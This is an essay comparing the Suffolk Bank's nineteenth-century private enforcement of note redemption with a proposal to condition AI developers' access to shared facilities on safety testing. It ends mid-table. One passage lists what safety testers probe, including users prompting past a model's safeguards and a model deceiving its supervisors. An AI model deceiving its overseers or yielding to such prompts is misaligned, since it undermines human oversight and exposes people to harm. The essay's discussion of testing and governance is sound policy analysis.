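# The Suffolk Bank's Private Enforcement and the Case for Making Access to Shared AI Facilities Depend on Safety Testing

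## Private bank notes, AI safety testing and the question of access

The Suffolk Bank, a private bank in Boston, opened in 1818 and ran a clearing system for New England's paper money from 1825 to 1858. In those decades nearly all American paper money consisted of notes issued by private banks, which promised to pay the holder specie (gold or silver coin) on demand. Some banks kept enough coin to honour that promise, while others counted on their notes not being presented for payment. The Suffolk Bank had no legal authority over these banks, but it gathered their notes in bulk and made them pay. By 1838 it was redeeming the notes of more than three hundred banks.

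Economists often cite the Suffolk Bank as a case of private companies keeping order among themselves. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems face a similar problem, because a company that takes less care can get ahead of one that takes more. Could they run a service that others in the industry want and open it only to companies that carry out agreed safety tests?

### Paper money in New England around 1818

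Boston merchants in 1818 sorted the paper money they took in into two parcels, according to *The Suffolk Bank* (Whitney, 1878). Whitney was president of the bank's successor and wrote from its records. One parcel was for "current" notes, which came from solvent Boston banks and passed at par, or full face value. The other was for "uncurrent" notes, which merchants could not deposit or use to pay off a debt at a bank. They could sell these notes to a dealer at a discount from face value, which they had to look up in a published list or ask about at an exchange office. The discount started at one per cent and rose with the distance to the issuing bank and with doubts about its soundness. A reference article, *Suffolk Bank System*, gives a range of half a per cent to five per cent.

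Bostonians called the notes of all banks outside the city "foreign money", and the banks themselves country banks, even those in a sizeable town like Providence. Lake (1947), in *The End of the Suffolk System*, describes the outcome as a double currency. Boston's banks accepted only Boston notes for deposit, while ordinary trade ran on foreign money. (Confusingly, people also called this everyday paper "current money", the reverse of Whitney's usage.)

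Notes traded at a discount because someone had to carry them back to the issuing bank to collect the coin, and by then the bank might not have the coin or might have failed. Lake writes that some country banks had issued more notes than they could redeem. Others used tricks to delay payment, on the grounds that a request for coin was an imposition that cut into their lawful circulation.

### Why a distant bank gained from notes that were hard to redeem

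A bank made money on its notes by lending them at interest, and printing them cost very little. But the bank had to pay out coin when a note was returned, and the coin it kept in its vault for this earned nothing. The longer its notes stayed in circulation, the less coin the bank needed.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose every bank keeps enough coin to pay one week's returning notes and lends the rest at six per cent. Suppose also that a Boston bank's notes come back after five weeks on average and a distant bank's after twenty.

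| | Boston bank | Distant bank, same amount of notes | Distant bank, same amount of coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in circulation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Notes returning each week | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Coin in the vault | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Lent at interest | $8,000 | $9,500 | $38,000 |
| Interest in a year | $480 | $570 | $2,280 |

With the same notes outstanding, the distant bank earns a little more. The greater temptation, shown in the last column, is that it can keep four times as many notes in circulation on the same $2,000 of coin and earn nearly five times the interest. It is also much more vulnerable to a rush of noteholders, because it has one dollar of coin for every twenty of notes, while the Boston bank has one for every five.

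The discount helped to protect country banks from having to redeem their notes. A merchant who had both Boston and country notes would deposit the Boston ones and spend the others. According to *Suffolk Bank System*, country notes circulated more actively among merchants because the city banks would not accept them at par. *New England System* reports that country banks at first resisted redemption in Boston because they had found that a slight discount gave their notes a wider circulation. A one per cent discount on a $100 note was only a dollar, too little to justify a trip to Maine to redeem it at full value.

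This hurt banks whose notes were easy to redeem. In April 1824 two directors of the Suffolk Bank, John Lowell and William Lawrence, described the damage in a letter to the other Boston banks, which Whitney reprints. Boston's banks held $10.15 million of New England's banking capital, slightly more than half. Yet they kept only about $300,000 of notes in lasting circulation, against some $7.5 million for the country banks, an estimate that assumed country notes came to three quarters of country capital. Lowell and Lawrence attributed the gap to "the very difficulty and uncertainty of means of enforcing this payment". They added that country banks were also taking borrowers from Boston's banks by lending heavily in the city, through agents and at reduced rates. The Suffolk Bank had already begun sending country notes back to their issuers for coin, but worse notes had replaced some of them.

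This was a complaint from competitors. Lowell and Lawrence told their colleagues to expect a circulation of $3 million if the plan worked, and Lake faults Whitney for always defending the bank's policies. But the mechanism does not depend on their motives. A bank whose notes anyone could cash nearby got them back quickly and lost the interest it would have earned while they circulated.

Official inspection was not very effective. Whitney describes new banks in the 1830s that borrowed coin for a day so that the state's Bank Commissioner could count it, then replaced it the next day with promissory notes from their own stockholders.

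### Frontier developers and safety tests

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Safety testers try to find out what harm such a model could do, early enough for the company to retrain it, add safeguards or hold back its release. They check, for instance, whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, whether users can use prompts to get past its safeguards, and whether it deceives the people who supervise it.

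Safety testing takes staff, computing power and time, and fixing any faults it finds takes more time. Suppose two developers finish comparable models on the same day. One spends six weeks on tests and another four fixing a fault they reveal, while the other starts selling immediately. The second developer has the customers to itself for ten weeks and can put the income towards its next model. If its model has the same fault, much of the harm will fall on other people. The distant bank was in roughly the same position, since it kept the interest while the noteholders bore the risk.

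Wagman (2026) writes in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that a company that slows down when its rival does not has "simply lost ground". Wagman is a lawyer who has led work on international rules against money laundering. She considers the companies' own safety rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to be serious efforts. Their weakness, in her view, is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose.

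Her opinion article does not measure how far a careful company falls behind its competitors. The gap may sometimes be small, because some tests can run alongside other work and a developer whose model causes a disaster can expect to be sued and to lose customers. But the risk of ruin did not stop many New England banks from being reckless.

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members share safety research and information about risks, but companies can sell models without belonging. CeFPro Connect, a trade publication for the financial industry, reports that Anthropic has since gone further by proposing a coordinated mechanism through which the leading developers could pause if risks exceeded society's ability to manage them.

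A pause would have to bind all the leading companies at about the same time. A shared facility, meaning a service that several frontier developers own or run together and that others would want to use, could work on one company at a time by admitting only developers that had carried out the agreed tests. Its success would depend on how badly outsiders need the service, whether anybody can check that a company has done the tests, and competition law, under which agreements between rivals to shut out another firm are suspect.

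The history of the Suffolk Bank raises a similar suspicion. In *The Efficiency of Self-Regulated Payments Systems*, Calomiris and Kahn (1996) argue that its privately enforced rules stopped banks from free riding, or taking excessive risks while relying on the whole group's good reputation. They also record an opposing view, that the Boston banks were using their position to extract money from weaker rivals. A facility run by the largest AI companies would be open to both interpretations.

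### Earlier comparisons between banking and AI

Other writers have drawn on the history of finance for ideas about governing AI, but their published work does not seem to discuss the Suffolk Bank. A comparison may well exist in an obscure source.

The nearest is by two executives of the software company Salesforce. Savarese and Niles (2026), in *The 19th century banking problem that AI hasn’t solved yet*, begin in London in 1832, where clerks from thirty-one competing banks met every afternoon at the Bankers' Clearing House to settle what their employers owed one another. Every bank needed to take part, and none could do so anonymously. When one broke the rules, they write, the others stopped dealing with it. They want a similar order for AI agents, programs that will negotiate prices and contracts on behalf of different companies. Each agent would have a registered identity and a reputation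 it could lose, a human would answer for its decisions, and the most serious ones would go to a person for review.

This resembles the idea of a shared facility in using access as leverage, but Savarese and Niles are concerned with how agents behave in a negotiation. They do not discuss whether the developer of the underlying model tested it for dangerous abilities. They also acknowledge a difficulty with their comparison, which is that an AI model can respond differently each time to the same situation, whereas a debt of £500 between two London banks was exactly £500. Any test of a model's conduct therefore gives a less certain result than a count of coins.

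Wagman models her proposal on the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Governments would agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria about real-world outcomes, and independent panels of experts would judge whether companies and states met them. Those that did would gain trust and market access, while the rest would face rising costs. She, too, makes access the reward for compliance, but she relies on a coalition of states such as the G20 to back it. The Suffolk Bank is of interest as a precedent because it managed without such a coalition.

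### A common mistake about the Suffolk Bank

Encyclopedia of Money (2013), a reference site, is right that the Suffolk Bank's system could "coerce the country banks" without any legal sanction. But the Suffolk did not do this by requiring every bank to hold a set reserve of coin and refusing the notes of any that fell short. Brief accounts tend to describe it that way, which makes it resemble the London story.

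The Suffolk Bank set no reserve ratio, so each country bank decided how much coin to hold in its own vault. A country bank that opened an account left a permanent, interest-free deposit of $2,000 or more, depending on the bank's size, and was supposed to keep enough additional money in Boston to cover its notes as they arrived. In 1836, with the system in full operation, coin had fallen to less than 7.5 per cent of the banks' notes and deposits, by Whitney's account the lowest level then known. *Suffolk Bank System* reports that Massachusetts did not impose a reserve by law until 1858, when it set one at 15 per cent.

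Membership could reduce a bank's need for coin, which Clement (2010), in *The Suffolk System*, gives as a reason why most New England banks had joined by the early 1830s. In 1824 the country banks had feared that they would have to keep more coin. The two claims are compatible because a bank that had hardly ever had to redeem its notes now needed more coin than before, but less than if it had paid out coin for every note at its own counter. The Suffolk Bank reduced the need for coin by setting the notes a bank sent in against the notes it owed, and by lending to it when it ran short.

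The Suffolk Bank also did not routinely refuse notes. In 1832 its cashier told the Bank of Rutland, in Vermont, that its notes would be "received and counted" whether or not it kept a permanent deposit. When a bank fell behind, the Suffolk usually threatened to send that bank's notes back and demand coin for them. It refused notes outright only as a last resort, as it did with many Maine banks that could not pay what they owed after the financial panic of 1837.

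Every note the Suffolk Bank held was a debt, so the bank could demand payment long before it had to exclude anyone. A developer that skips a safety test owes its competitors no such debt. A shared AI facility would therefore have to start by refusing access, which was the Suffolk Bank's last resort, unless it could find a milder penalty, such as a higher fee or slower service.

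## How the Suffolk Bank made other banks redeem their notes

The Suffolk Bank began buying country banks' notes to profit from the discount. Boston's New England Bank had been buying such notes below face value and returning them to the issuing banks for coin since 1814, according to the National Monetary Commission's *State Banking Before Civil War* (1910). In February 1819 the Suffolk's directors decided to compete. Whitney reports that they would buy the same notes as the New England Bank at the same discounts. A country bank that left a permanent deposit of $5,000 with the Suffolk, and kept enough additional money there to cover its notes, could buy those notes back at the discounted price. If a bank refused, the Suffolk would return its notes for payment whenever the directors chose.

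Suppose the Suffolk bought $1,000 of a bank's notes for $990. It returned them for $990 if the bank had made the deposit. If the bank had refused, the Suffolk sent a messenger to its counter to demand $1,000 in coin, and the extra $10 went towards his journey. But the $5,000 deposit would have earned $300 a year at six per cent, so the one per cent saving outweighed the lost interest only if more than $30,000 of the bank's notes came back through the Suffolk each year. The directors waived the $5,000 for the banks of Providence and Newport and for twenty-three others that already had accounts, as long as they made all their deposits at the Suffolk. They also authorised their president to negotiate agreements with any bank not to buy its notes.

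Competition between the two Boston banks soon cut the discount on Massachusetts notes from one per cent to half a per cent or less. Merchants benefited, but by 1822 the Suffolk was earning so little from the business that it abolished the post of discount clerk.

The Suffolk was also making enemies. Early in 1824 a messenger took $22,600 in notes back to the Springfield bank that had issued them and asked for coin. The bank could not pay in full, and after a long delay the messenger accepted a $5,000 draft on its Boston agents, at a small discount, as part of the payment. One of the agents then went to the Suffolk and abused its president in front of the cashier. The Suffolk's directors sent copies of the correspondence that followed to every bank in Boston, with a statement that they need not defend the right of one corporation to demand from another "the payment of its just debts". Seven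 years later someone tried and failed to have the episode struck from the Suffolk's records.

### The Boston banks combine

In April 1824, Lowell and Lawrence wrote to the other Boston banks and gave two reasons for acting together. One was the risk in the notes themselves. Since the end of January, the Suffolk had taken in nearly a million dollars of country paper and collected on most of it without loss. But "a worse description of paper" had replaced some of it, and the Suffolk might lose money trying to collect on that. Every bank in Boston would gain from driving bad notes out, so Lowell and Lawrence thought they should all share the risk.

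The other reason, which probably mattered more, was the Boston banks' small share of the circulation. The National Monetary Commission cites Nathan Appleton, who wrote in 1831 that the banks put up the money mainly because they expected their own circulation to grow. Appleton had been one of the Suffolk's largest original stockholders and, briefly, a director, so he had no obvious reason to make the banks' motives look more selfish than they were.

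Seven of the city's eleven banks agreed to raise $300,000. The Suffolk contributed $60,000, the State and Massachusetts banks $50,000 each, the Union and the Manufacturers and Mechanics' $40,000 each, and the Columbian and the Eagle $30,000 each. They would share profits and losses in the same proportions. They voted to return to their issuers for redemption all notes from banks outside Massachusetts, including those from Maine, which the letter had singled out, and notes from any other banks their committee chose.

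The seven banks paid their contributions in their own notes, so when the Suffolk, as their agent, bought a Maine bank's note, it paid with a Boston one. The Suffolk then sent the Maine note back to the bank that had issued it to be redeemed for coin, and the Boston note stayed in circulation in its place.

The Suffolk began work as agent on 24 May 1824. Country bankers called the group the "Holy Alliance", after the pact between the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia, and the Suffolk itself the "Six Tailed Bashaw". (A bashaw, or pasha, was an Ottoman governor, who showed his rank by the number of horse-tails on his standard. Three was a great many.)

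A year later the associated banks made a change that mattered more than the fund. From May 1825 the Suffolk credited them with the full face value of any country notes their depositors brought in. A Boston bank could now take a country note from a customer at no loss, and merchants had less reason to keep passing such notes from hand to hand. So many notes reached the Suffolk that in December it asked the other banks to put off drawing on their credits as long as they could, and told its New York agent to stop buying notes there.

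It is hard to say when the association ended and the Suffolk began to act alone. Henry Stone, its president, told the Bank of Montpelier in 1842 that no such association had existed "for more than eighteen years". That would put the end in the middle of 1824, within weeks of the beginning. This cannot be right, because the agreement of May 1825 came later, and Whitney reports that the Suffolk charged the associated banks $600 towards a bonus for its clerks that November. *The End of the Suffolk System* reports that the Massachusetts and Union banks had left by the end of 1824, and cites an entry of March 1826 in the directors' records alongside their departure. The remaining banks may have left around March 1826.

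Stone had a motive for choosing an early date, since he was answering a complaint about the "Associated Banks" and wanted to present the Suffolk as "independent and free as the Bank of Montpelier". But he was right about how the business worked for most of its existence. *The Suffolk Banking System reconsidered*, a 1998 working paper, argues that the Suffolk alone owned and operated the system, rather than a coalition of Boston banks running it for the public good. The difference matters for AI companies because competition law treats an agreement between rivals more strictly than one company's own decision.

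### What an account involved

By about 1827 the Suffolk was offering most country banks the same arrangement. The permanent deposit had fallen to $2,000 for a bank with a capital of $100,000 or less. In return, the Suffolk redeemed at par any of the bank's notes that reached it, from any source, and charged them once a week to an additional balance the bank kept there. If the notes exceeded this balance, the bank paid interest on the overdraft. If the overdraft grew larger than the permanent deposit, the Suffolk could return the notes to the bank that issued them and demand coin.

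A country bank could also add to its balance at the Suffolk by sending in other banks' notes. The Suffolk accepted the notes of any New England bank in good standing at full value and credited them the next day. This was the valuable part of the service, because country banks regularly took in such notes and would otherwise have had to sort them and carry them to dozens of towns to redeem them.

The Suffolk took on that trouble and some of the risk. When the Bank of Rutland complained about the price in 1832, the Suffolk's cashier replied that turning some of these notes into coin cost one and a half per cent. He added that he was holding $18,005 in notes of the Burrillville Bank, which had just failed, and doubted he would ever be paid for them. He said Rutland was free to redeem its notes at its own counter, but it should not then expect the Suffolk to accept other banks' notes in payment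 at par.

A writer in the *Merchants' Magazine* calculated in 1841 that the Suffolk's system cost a bank with $100,000 of capital and about $50,000 of notes in circulation $600 a year, the same as buying an equal amount of Boston funds at the ordinary rate of exchange. The bank lost $180 a year in interest on its permanent deposit of $3,000. It spent roughly $300 a year sending money to Boston to cover the notes that came back, about $10,000 a month. Other expenses made up the rest. The National Monetary Commission repeats these figures, but the writer was defending the Suffolk, and a bank whose notes came back faster would have paid more.

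As an invented example based on these figures, suppose that in 1830 the Millbrook Bank has a permanent deposit of $3,000 at the Suffolk and starts the month with another $1,000 to cover its notes.

| Week | Millbrook notes redeemed | Other banks' notes sent in | Coin sent in | Balance at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $2,000 | none | $500 |
| 2 | $2,500 | $1,500 | none | –$500 |
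| 3 | $3,500 | $500 | none | –$3,500 |
| 4 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 | $500 |
| Month | $10,000 | $6,000 | $3,500 | |

In the first week most of the notes cancel out. In the second, Millbrook goes slightly into debt and owes 58 cents in interest for the week, at six per cent a year. In the third, its overdraft exceeds its permanent deposit by $500, perhaps because it has made a batch of new loans and the borrowers have spent its notes with merchants who deal in Boston. The Suffolk may then return the notes to Millbrook for redemption.

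The interest on this larger overdraft is still only about four dollars a week, which would hardly worry Millbrook's directors. They would worry more about a messenger demanding $3,500 in coin if the bank had only $3,000 in its vault. Millbrook therefore finds the coin in the fourth week, before the messenger sets out. Over the month, it has redeemed $10,000 of notes with $3,500 in coin, $6,000 in other banks' notes and $500 from its opening balance.

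In 1831 the Suffolk started charging redeemed notes to each bank's account every day. Banks used to a week's grace now had to have the money at the Suffolk sooner.

### From a warning letter to refusal

When a bank fell behind, the Suffolk usually began with a letter. Whitney reprints one from September 1833, addressed to a bank with an overdraft of about $16,000. The bank had until Saturday to pay. If it didn't, the Suffolk would send its notes back on Monday to be redeemed in specie. The Suffolk's directors voted at the same time that whenever the Suffolk set such a deadline, its president had to "carry it strictly into effect". This made it harder for him to grant more time to a banker with a good excuse.

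In the letter of 1833, the Suffolk also announced that it would no longer allow anyone to overdraw, but it did not keep to this. In April 1836 it wrote to forty-four banks that together owed it $664,000, an average of about $15,000 each, and told them again that it could not allow any further overdrafts. At the beginning of December 1841 it warned 103 banks to settle at once or have their notes sent home.

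The Suffolk had to announce the rule three times in eight years, so it was plainly not in force for much of that period. The bank earned interest on overdrafts and seems to have tolerated them while money was plentiful, but it called them in when it ran short itself. In 1836 it was losing coin so fast that it cut its own lending from $1,411,000 to $500,000. In October 1841, when the president of the Bangor Bank asked for a loan to put his account in order, Stone refused and said he was glad that Bangor could "hear the thunder before the lightning reaches you". A country bank could therefore go for years without much pressure and then have to find coin just when it was scarcest.

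Large debtors may have had an easier time than small ones. A small bank that owed $16,000 had been given until Saturday. In 1838 the Merchants' Bank of Providence, which redeemed the notes of Rhode Island's banks on the Suffolk's behalf, owed more than $350,000, partly because the Suffolk had offered those banks help during the panic of 1837. Stone told the Merchants' Bank to bring the debt down to $100,000, and in July and again in September he threatened to send the notes home. In December the two banks agreed on a new limit of $50,000. Whitney nevertheless insists that the directors treated every bank alike, and they did turn down all requests for interest on permanent deposits.

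If the letter failed, a messenger took the notes to the bank that had issued them. Anyone who held a Springfield note could ask for coin in Springfield, but few people had enough of them to make the journey worthwhile. It was worthwhile for the Suffolk, which had $22,600 of them and needed only one man to carry them all.

The Suffolk's final step was to stop accepting a bank's notes, and merchants watched for this. *The Bankers' Magazine* wrote in 1846 (quoted in Financial History, 2019) that people knew a New England bank was insolvent when the Suffolk refused its notes, whatever happened at the bank's own counter. In Maine, according to the National Monetary Commission, a bank lost its good standing when it was "thrown out of Suffolk". Its notes could still circulate near home, but a trader buying goods in Boston would not want them.

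Cutting off a bank was costly for the Suffolk too, because it still had to recover what the bank already owed. It took what it could get from the Maine banks it cut off after the panic of 1837, sometimes a guarantee signed by a bank's directors and main stockholders, and sometimes land in Bangor or Oldtown. The Suffolk could not get rid of most of the land until 1842.

A small bank in South Royalston, Vermont, went through nearly all of this in 1852, after asking for different terms from everyone else's. The Suffolk refused, warned that it would return the bank's notes for payment in coin, and then sent a messenger with $10,000 of them. Instead of paying, the bank used a Vermont legal procedure to have the notes seized and the messenger arrested. The Suffolk went to court to get the notes back and announced that it would take no more of them. The other Vermont banks then stepped in and asked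 for a settlement. South Royalston had resisted the demand for coin, but it accepted the usual terms once the Suffolk had stopped taking its notes.

These methods worked only while banks were paying out coin. On 12 May 1837 the banks of Boston, including the Suffolk, suspended specie payments, a day after the banks of New York and Providence did. Whitney writes that this immediately ended "all coercive measures". Sending a messenger to demand coin was pointless once a bank had stopped giving it to anybody. Some country banks closed their accounts, and many in Maine were inclined to. The Suffolk now had to rely on persuasion, and wrote to them constantly. Many banks stayed because their notes were still accepted all over the country, while the notes of banks that left were accepted only in their own neighbourhoods.

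### What the law supplied

The Suffolk was a private company, but its enforcement depended on the courts upholding its right to demand specie for notes. Earlier in the century, bankers had not taken that right for granted. The National Monetary Commission describes how Vermont's attorney-general once brought a Boston broker before a grand jury on the grounds that demanding specie from a Vermont bank was a crime.

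Massachusetts took the opposite view. In 1808 some Boston merchants formed an association to return notes to the banks that issued them and collect coin. Over the next year most of the country banks with many notes in circulation stopped payment. The state responded in 1810 with a penalty. A bank that failed to pay its notes on demand owed the holder two per cent a month until it paid. That is 24 per cent a year, four times the rate Millbrook was paying on its overdraft. If Millbrook had turned the messenger away and not paid for a month, it would have owed a penalty of $70 on the $3,500.

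Any noteholder could claim the penalty. In *Brown v. President of Penobscot Bank* (1812), John Brown won two per cent a month on notes the bank had refused to pay. A Massachusetts court later reasoned, in *Phillips v. Blake*, that the penalty was enough to make a bank note "equivalent to cash". The Suffolk's advantage was that it held many notes and could afford to sue.

Early on, the Suffolk Bank's agent took about $3,000 of notes one morning to the Lincoln Bank in Bath, Maine, which was open from nine until one. The cashier offered him Boston notes or a draft on a Boston bank. When the agent insisted on specie, the cashier began counting out coins no larger than a quarter, and had reached about $500 by closing time. The agent offered to take the bank's own count on trust, but the cashier refused.

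Justice Joseph Story of the United States Supreme Court heard *Suffolk Bank v. Lincoln Bank* as a circuit judge in 1821. He told the jury that a bank must have its coin counted or weighed in advance, or employ enough people to do it in time. A holder could demand the whole sum at once. The Suffolk did not have to accept a draft or another bank's notes, and in these circumstances it could have refused even its own notes. If slow counting prevented payment that day, the bank had neglected to pay, whatever the cashier intended. The jury awarded the Suffolk its money and the two per cent.

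After this, country banks had few ways left to avoid redeeming their notes. When two Nantucket banks, the Phoenix and the Pacific, failed to redeem theirs in late 1825, the Suffolk sent a special messenger and waited two months for a settlement. The Suffolk received ordinary interest until the day of its demand and two per cent a month after that.

The Worcester Bank was a stronger opponent because it had the money to redeem its notes. It kept its Boston deposit with the New England Bank and refused to move it to the Suffolk. In 1826 the Suffolk gathered $38,000 of Worcester's notes, more than half of those in circulation, and presented them together. Worcester offered a draft on the New England Bank, where it had $39,000. The Suffolk's messenger said he would take the draft if Worcester moved its deposit. Worcester refused, paid $28,000 in coin, and sent someone to Boston with the rest.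 The Suffolk rejected this money and sent a sheriff to attach (legally hold) Worcester's real estate as security for a lawsuit.

Financial History counts this among the Suffolk's "threats and intimidation", and it is hard to disagree. Whitney maintains that the Suffolk never made banks keep an account with it and only wanted them to redeem their notes somewhere convenient. That may describe its later policy, but in 1826 Worcester was offering to redeem its notes in Boston, and the messenger objected to which bank held the money.

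The dispute reached the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1827. According to Chief Justice Parker's opinion in *Suffolk Bank v. Worcester Bank*, $20,000 was outstanding, whereas the Commission's account leaves $10,000. Worcester had deposited the full sum at the New England Bank for the Suffolk to collect. The Suffolk left it there for three or four months and claimed a penalty of two per cent a month, or between $1,200 and $1,600. Parker allowed the penalty for one day, about $13. He wrote that the law was "highly penal" and that Worcester was not to blame if the Suffolk refused its money. He allowed no ordinary interest after that first day and gave judgment to Worcester for its later legal costs.

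The Suffolk could use the law to get coin and to punish a bank that kept refusing to pay, but it could not collect a penalty from a bank that was ready to pay the next day. It also had no legal means of making a solvent bank open an account. It could still return with more notes and demand payment.

A state could also weaken the right, as Maine later did when, at the urging of the Veazie Bank of Bangor, it passed a law giving its banks some time to pay after a demand. When the Suffolk's messenger arrived, the Veazie Bank would acknowledge the demand and claim the delay. Meanwhile it sent funds to a friendly broker in Boston, who exchanged them for cheques on the Suffolk, cashed the cheques there for coin, and used the coin to pay for the notes.

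AI developers who wanted this kind of help from a court would first need an agreement under which skipping a safety test created a debt. They could sign a contract that made a fixed sum due for every month a test was late. The Worcester case suggests that a judge might read such a clause narrowly.

### Why the Suffolk watched its debtors

The Suffolk lent heavily to the banks it policed. Clement reports estimates by the economist Warren Weber that its members owed it about $700,000 on average in the 1830s and 1840s, and about $1 million in the 1850s. It also held bank notes worth about $450,000 in the 1830s and $700,000 in the 1850s. By the 1850s, it had roughly $1.7 million at stake in other banks, while its own capital was about $1 million. If one of those banks failed, the other members did not share the loss.

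The permanent deposits did not cover much of this. One of the forty-four banks that received the letter of 1836 owed, on average, $15,000, and the deposit for a small bank was $2,000 or $3,000. Stone complained in 1842 that the failure of a single Vermont bank, the Windsor, had cost the Suffolk almost as much as all the permanent deposits it had ever had from the others. (He seems to have meant the others in Vermont.)

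Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, examines arrangements under which banks paid for one another's failures. He hypothesizes that these schemes controlled risk to the extent that members had both the power and a reason to restrain each other. The Suffolk had a reason because it lent to other banks through overdrafts. Whitney points out that these loans also gave it power, because it could call in any overdraft and held the debtor's own notes, which were payable in coin on demand. A country bank used an overdraft to keep more notes in circulation than it otherwise could, and the more it relied on this, the less able it was to pay when the Suffolk demanded payment.

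This gave the Suffolk an interest in how other banks were run, and it told them its opinions. In 1842 it wrote to Job Lyman, the new president of the Bank of Woodstock in Vermont, which had an overdraft of about $18,000. Lyman's own letter showed that too many of his loans were "accommodation paper", promissory notes with no sale of goods behind them, which borrowers often could not pay when due. He apparently hoped to get out of debt by issuing more banknotes, with help from the season's wool and from Congress. The Suffolk agreed that the wool might bring some relief, but wrote that twelve years' experience had shown the wisdom of Congress to be a less safe basis for a circulation than "gold or silver or good mercantile paper". It urged him to change the kind of loans he made.

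The Suffolk gave the Eastern Bank of Bangor a similar lecture. It had lent the bank $18,000, and within days the bank was about $23,000 behind again. The Suffolk's directors refused to lend more and told the bank that this was no time to expand.

The Suffolk had no right to inspect a country bank's vault or books. It judged the bank by its account, which fell behind when the bank's notes came back faster than it could cover them, and by what the bank's officers revealed in letters asking for more time. This worked fairly well for spotting banks that had issued too many notes, but less well for finding bad loans. The Suffolk learned of Woodstock's bad loans because Lyman described them, by which time his bank was already $18,000 in debt.

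Whitney also credits the Suffolk with screening new banks. He writes that it would not open an account for a new bank unless it believed the public would be safe in taking that bank's notes, even where the deposit and its control over the overdraft would have protected the Suffolk itself. He does not name any bank it turned away or any standard a new bank had to meet. The screening does not seem to have been very strict. New England had 169 banks in 1830 and 321 in 1837, and Whitney says many of the new ones had "little or no real capital". Yet in 1838 the Suffolk was redeeming notes for more than three hundred banks. In June 1836, a few weeks after telling forty-four banks that coin was too scarce for any more overdrafts, it supplied $50,000 in coin to the Neponset Bank, which was about to open, and it had promised the same amount to another new bank, in Haverhill.

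## What the Suffolk system achieved, and for whom

From the mid-1820s to 1858, New England bank notes were accepted at face value almost anywhere in New England. Merchants there no longer had to look up discounts on local notes, as merchants in the rest of the country still did. Economists broadly agree on this result, but they disagree about whether the system also made the banks safer and who kept the money it saved.

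### Notes at face value

The discount on country notes had been shrinking for two decades before the Suffolk began clearing at par. *Lessons From a Laissez-Faire Payments System* (Rolnick, Smith and Weber, 1998) reports that in 1803 the Boston banks agreed to stop accepting country notes, hoping their own notes would dominate in the city. Brokers began buying the country notes instead and taking them back to the issuing banks to redeem for coin. Some of the Boston banks then became brokers too, which brought the discount down to 3 per cent. It was 1 per cent by 1818 and half a per cent soon after the Suffolk entered the business.

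Ordinary competition therefore caused most of the fall in the discount on country notes. The last half a per cent was still worth removing, because any discount kept merchants spending their country notes instead of depositing them.

Prices in Philadelphia suggest that the benefit reached beyond New England. The economist Gary Gorton collected them from a monthly guide to banknote values for the city's merchants, and *The United States' Experience with State Bank Notes*, a preliminary paper by Rolnick, Smith and Weber (1997), summarises his findings. Maine notes sold for half a per cent below face value in the 1840s and a quarter of a per cent below in the 1850s. Virginia notes sold for 0.5 to 2 per cent below, and most Ohio notes for 2 to 10 per cent below. Distance from Philadelphia does not explain why Maine notes sold for more than Virginia notes, since Maine is further away, but a dealer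 who bought a Maine note probably only had to get it to Boston to redeem it.

The volume of notes passing through the Suffolk grew enormously, as figures from the 1998 article show.

| | Notes received in a month | Compared with all Massachusetts notes in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1825 | $2 million | About half |
| 1841 | $9 million | About the same |
| 1851 | $20 million | About the same |
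| 1858 | Nearly $30 million | Almost one and a half times |

(The last column only gives a sense of scale, since the Suffolk was also handling notes from the other New England states.)

Whitney puts the total for 1857 at $400 million. The Suffolk set aside $40,000 that year for its counting and sorting department, or ten cents per $1,000 of notes. He compares this with the federal government's redemption bureau in Washington, which handled $214 million in the year to mid-1877 and spent more than seventy cents per $1,000 on salaries alone. The bureau dealt with about two thousand banks and the Suffolk with five hundred. But the Suffolk's clerks had to sort notes of every design and paper quality by the name of the bank, while the national notes carried each bank's number in red ink.

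The clerical work was remarkably cheap, but Whitney's figure of ten cents per $1,000 leaves out some costs. The department had about seventy clerks by the end of 1854, and money kept going missing. The Suffolk paid out $14,211 to cover these losses in October 1855 and $7,728 a year later, which would add a few cents per $1,000. The directors questioned every clerk in private and dismissed six whose habits looked suspicious, without proving anything against them. After one loss of $2,929, the president received exactly that amount in the post with a note reading "Lost by carelessness". Whitney's figure also excludes what the Suffolk lost when a bank failed while the Suffolk was holding its notes.

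### Whether fewer banks failed

Clement reports Weber's comparison of bank failures in two groups of states. In Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont, where banks belonged to the Suffolk system, 24 of 354 banks failed, or 6.8 per cent. In Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, 47 of 325 failed, or 14.5 per cent. At the second rate, the New England states would have lost about 51 banks. If banks failed independently, a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. But banks tend to fail in clusters, so the evidence is weaker than the numbers alone suggest.

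The two groups of states also differed in ways other than the Suffolk. *New England System* reports that the region's laws generally limited a bank's notes to 100 or 125 per cent of its capital, and required its owners to pay in that capital within a reasonable time. Massachusetts told its commissioners to visit every bank at least once every two years, according to their *Bank Commissioners' Report*. Visits did not stop banks from borrowing coin for the day, but they may have caught other problems. The two groups also had different trades, so a fall in the price of one crop or product would not have hurt their banks' borrowers equally.

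The type of bank may also matter. From 1838, New York let people open a "free bank" without asking the legislature for a charter, as long as they deposited bonds with the state as security for the bank's notes. Rolnick and colleagues count 449 such banks in New York up to 1863, so Weber's 325 banks in four states cannot include all of them. The failure rate for the second group could depend a good deal on which banks he counted.

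The Suffolk's influence may also show in what happened to people who held the notes. The preliminary paper of 1997 records how many banks closed in several states and how many of those paid their noteholders less than full value.

| | Period | Banks | Closed | Closed and paid below par | Share of all banks that paid below par |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 1790–1861 | 126 | 57 | 18 | 14% |
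| Massachusetts | 1790–1861 | 231 | 50 | 13 | 6% |
| Maryland | 1790–1861 | 58 | 26 | 11 | 19% |
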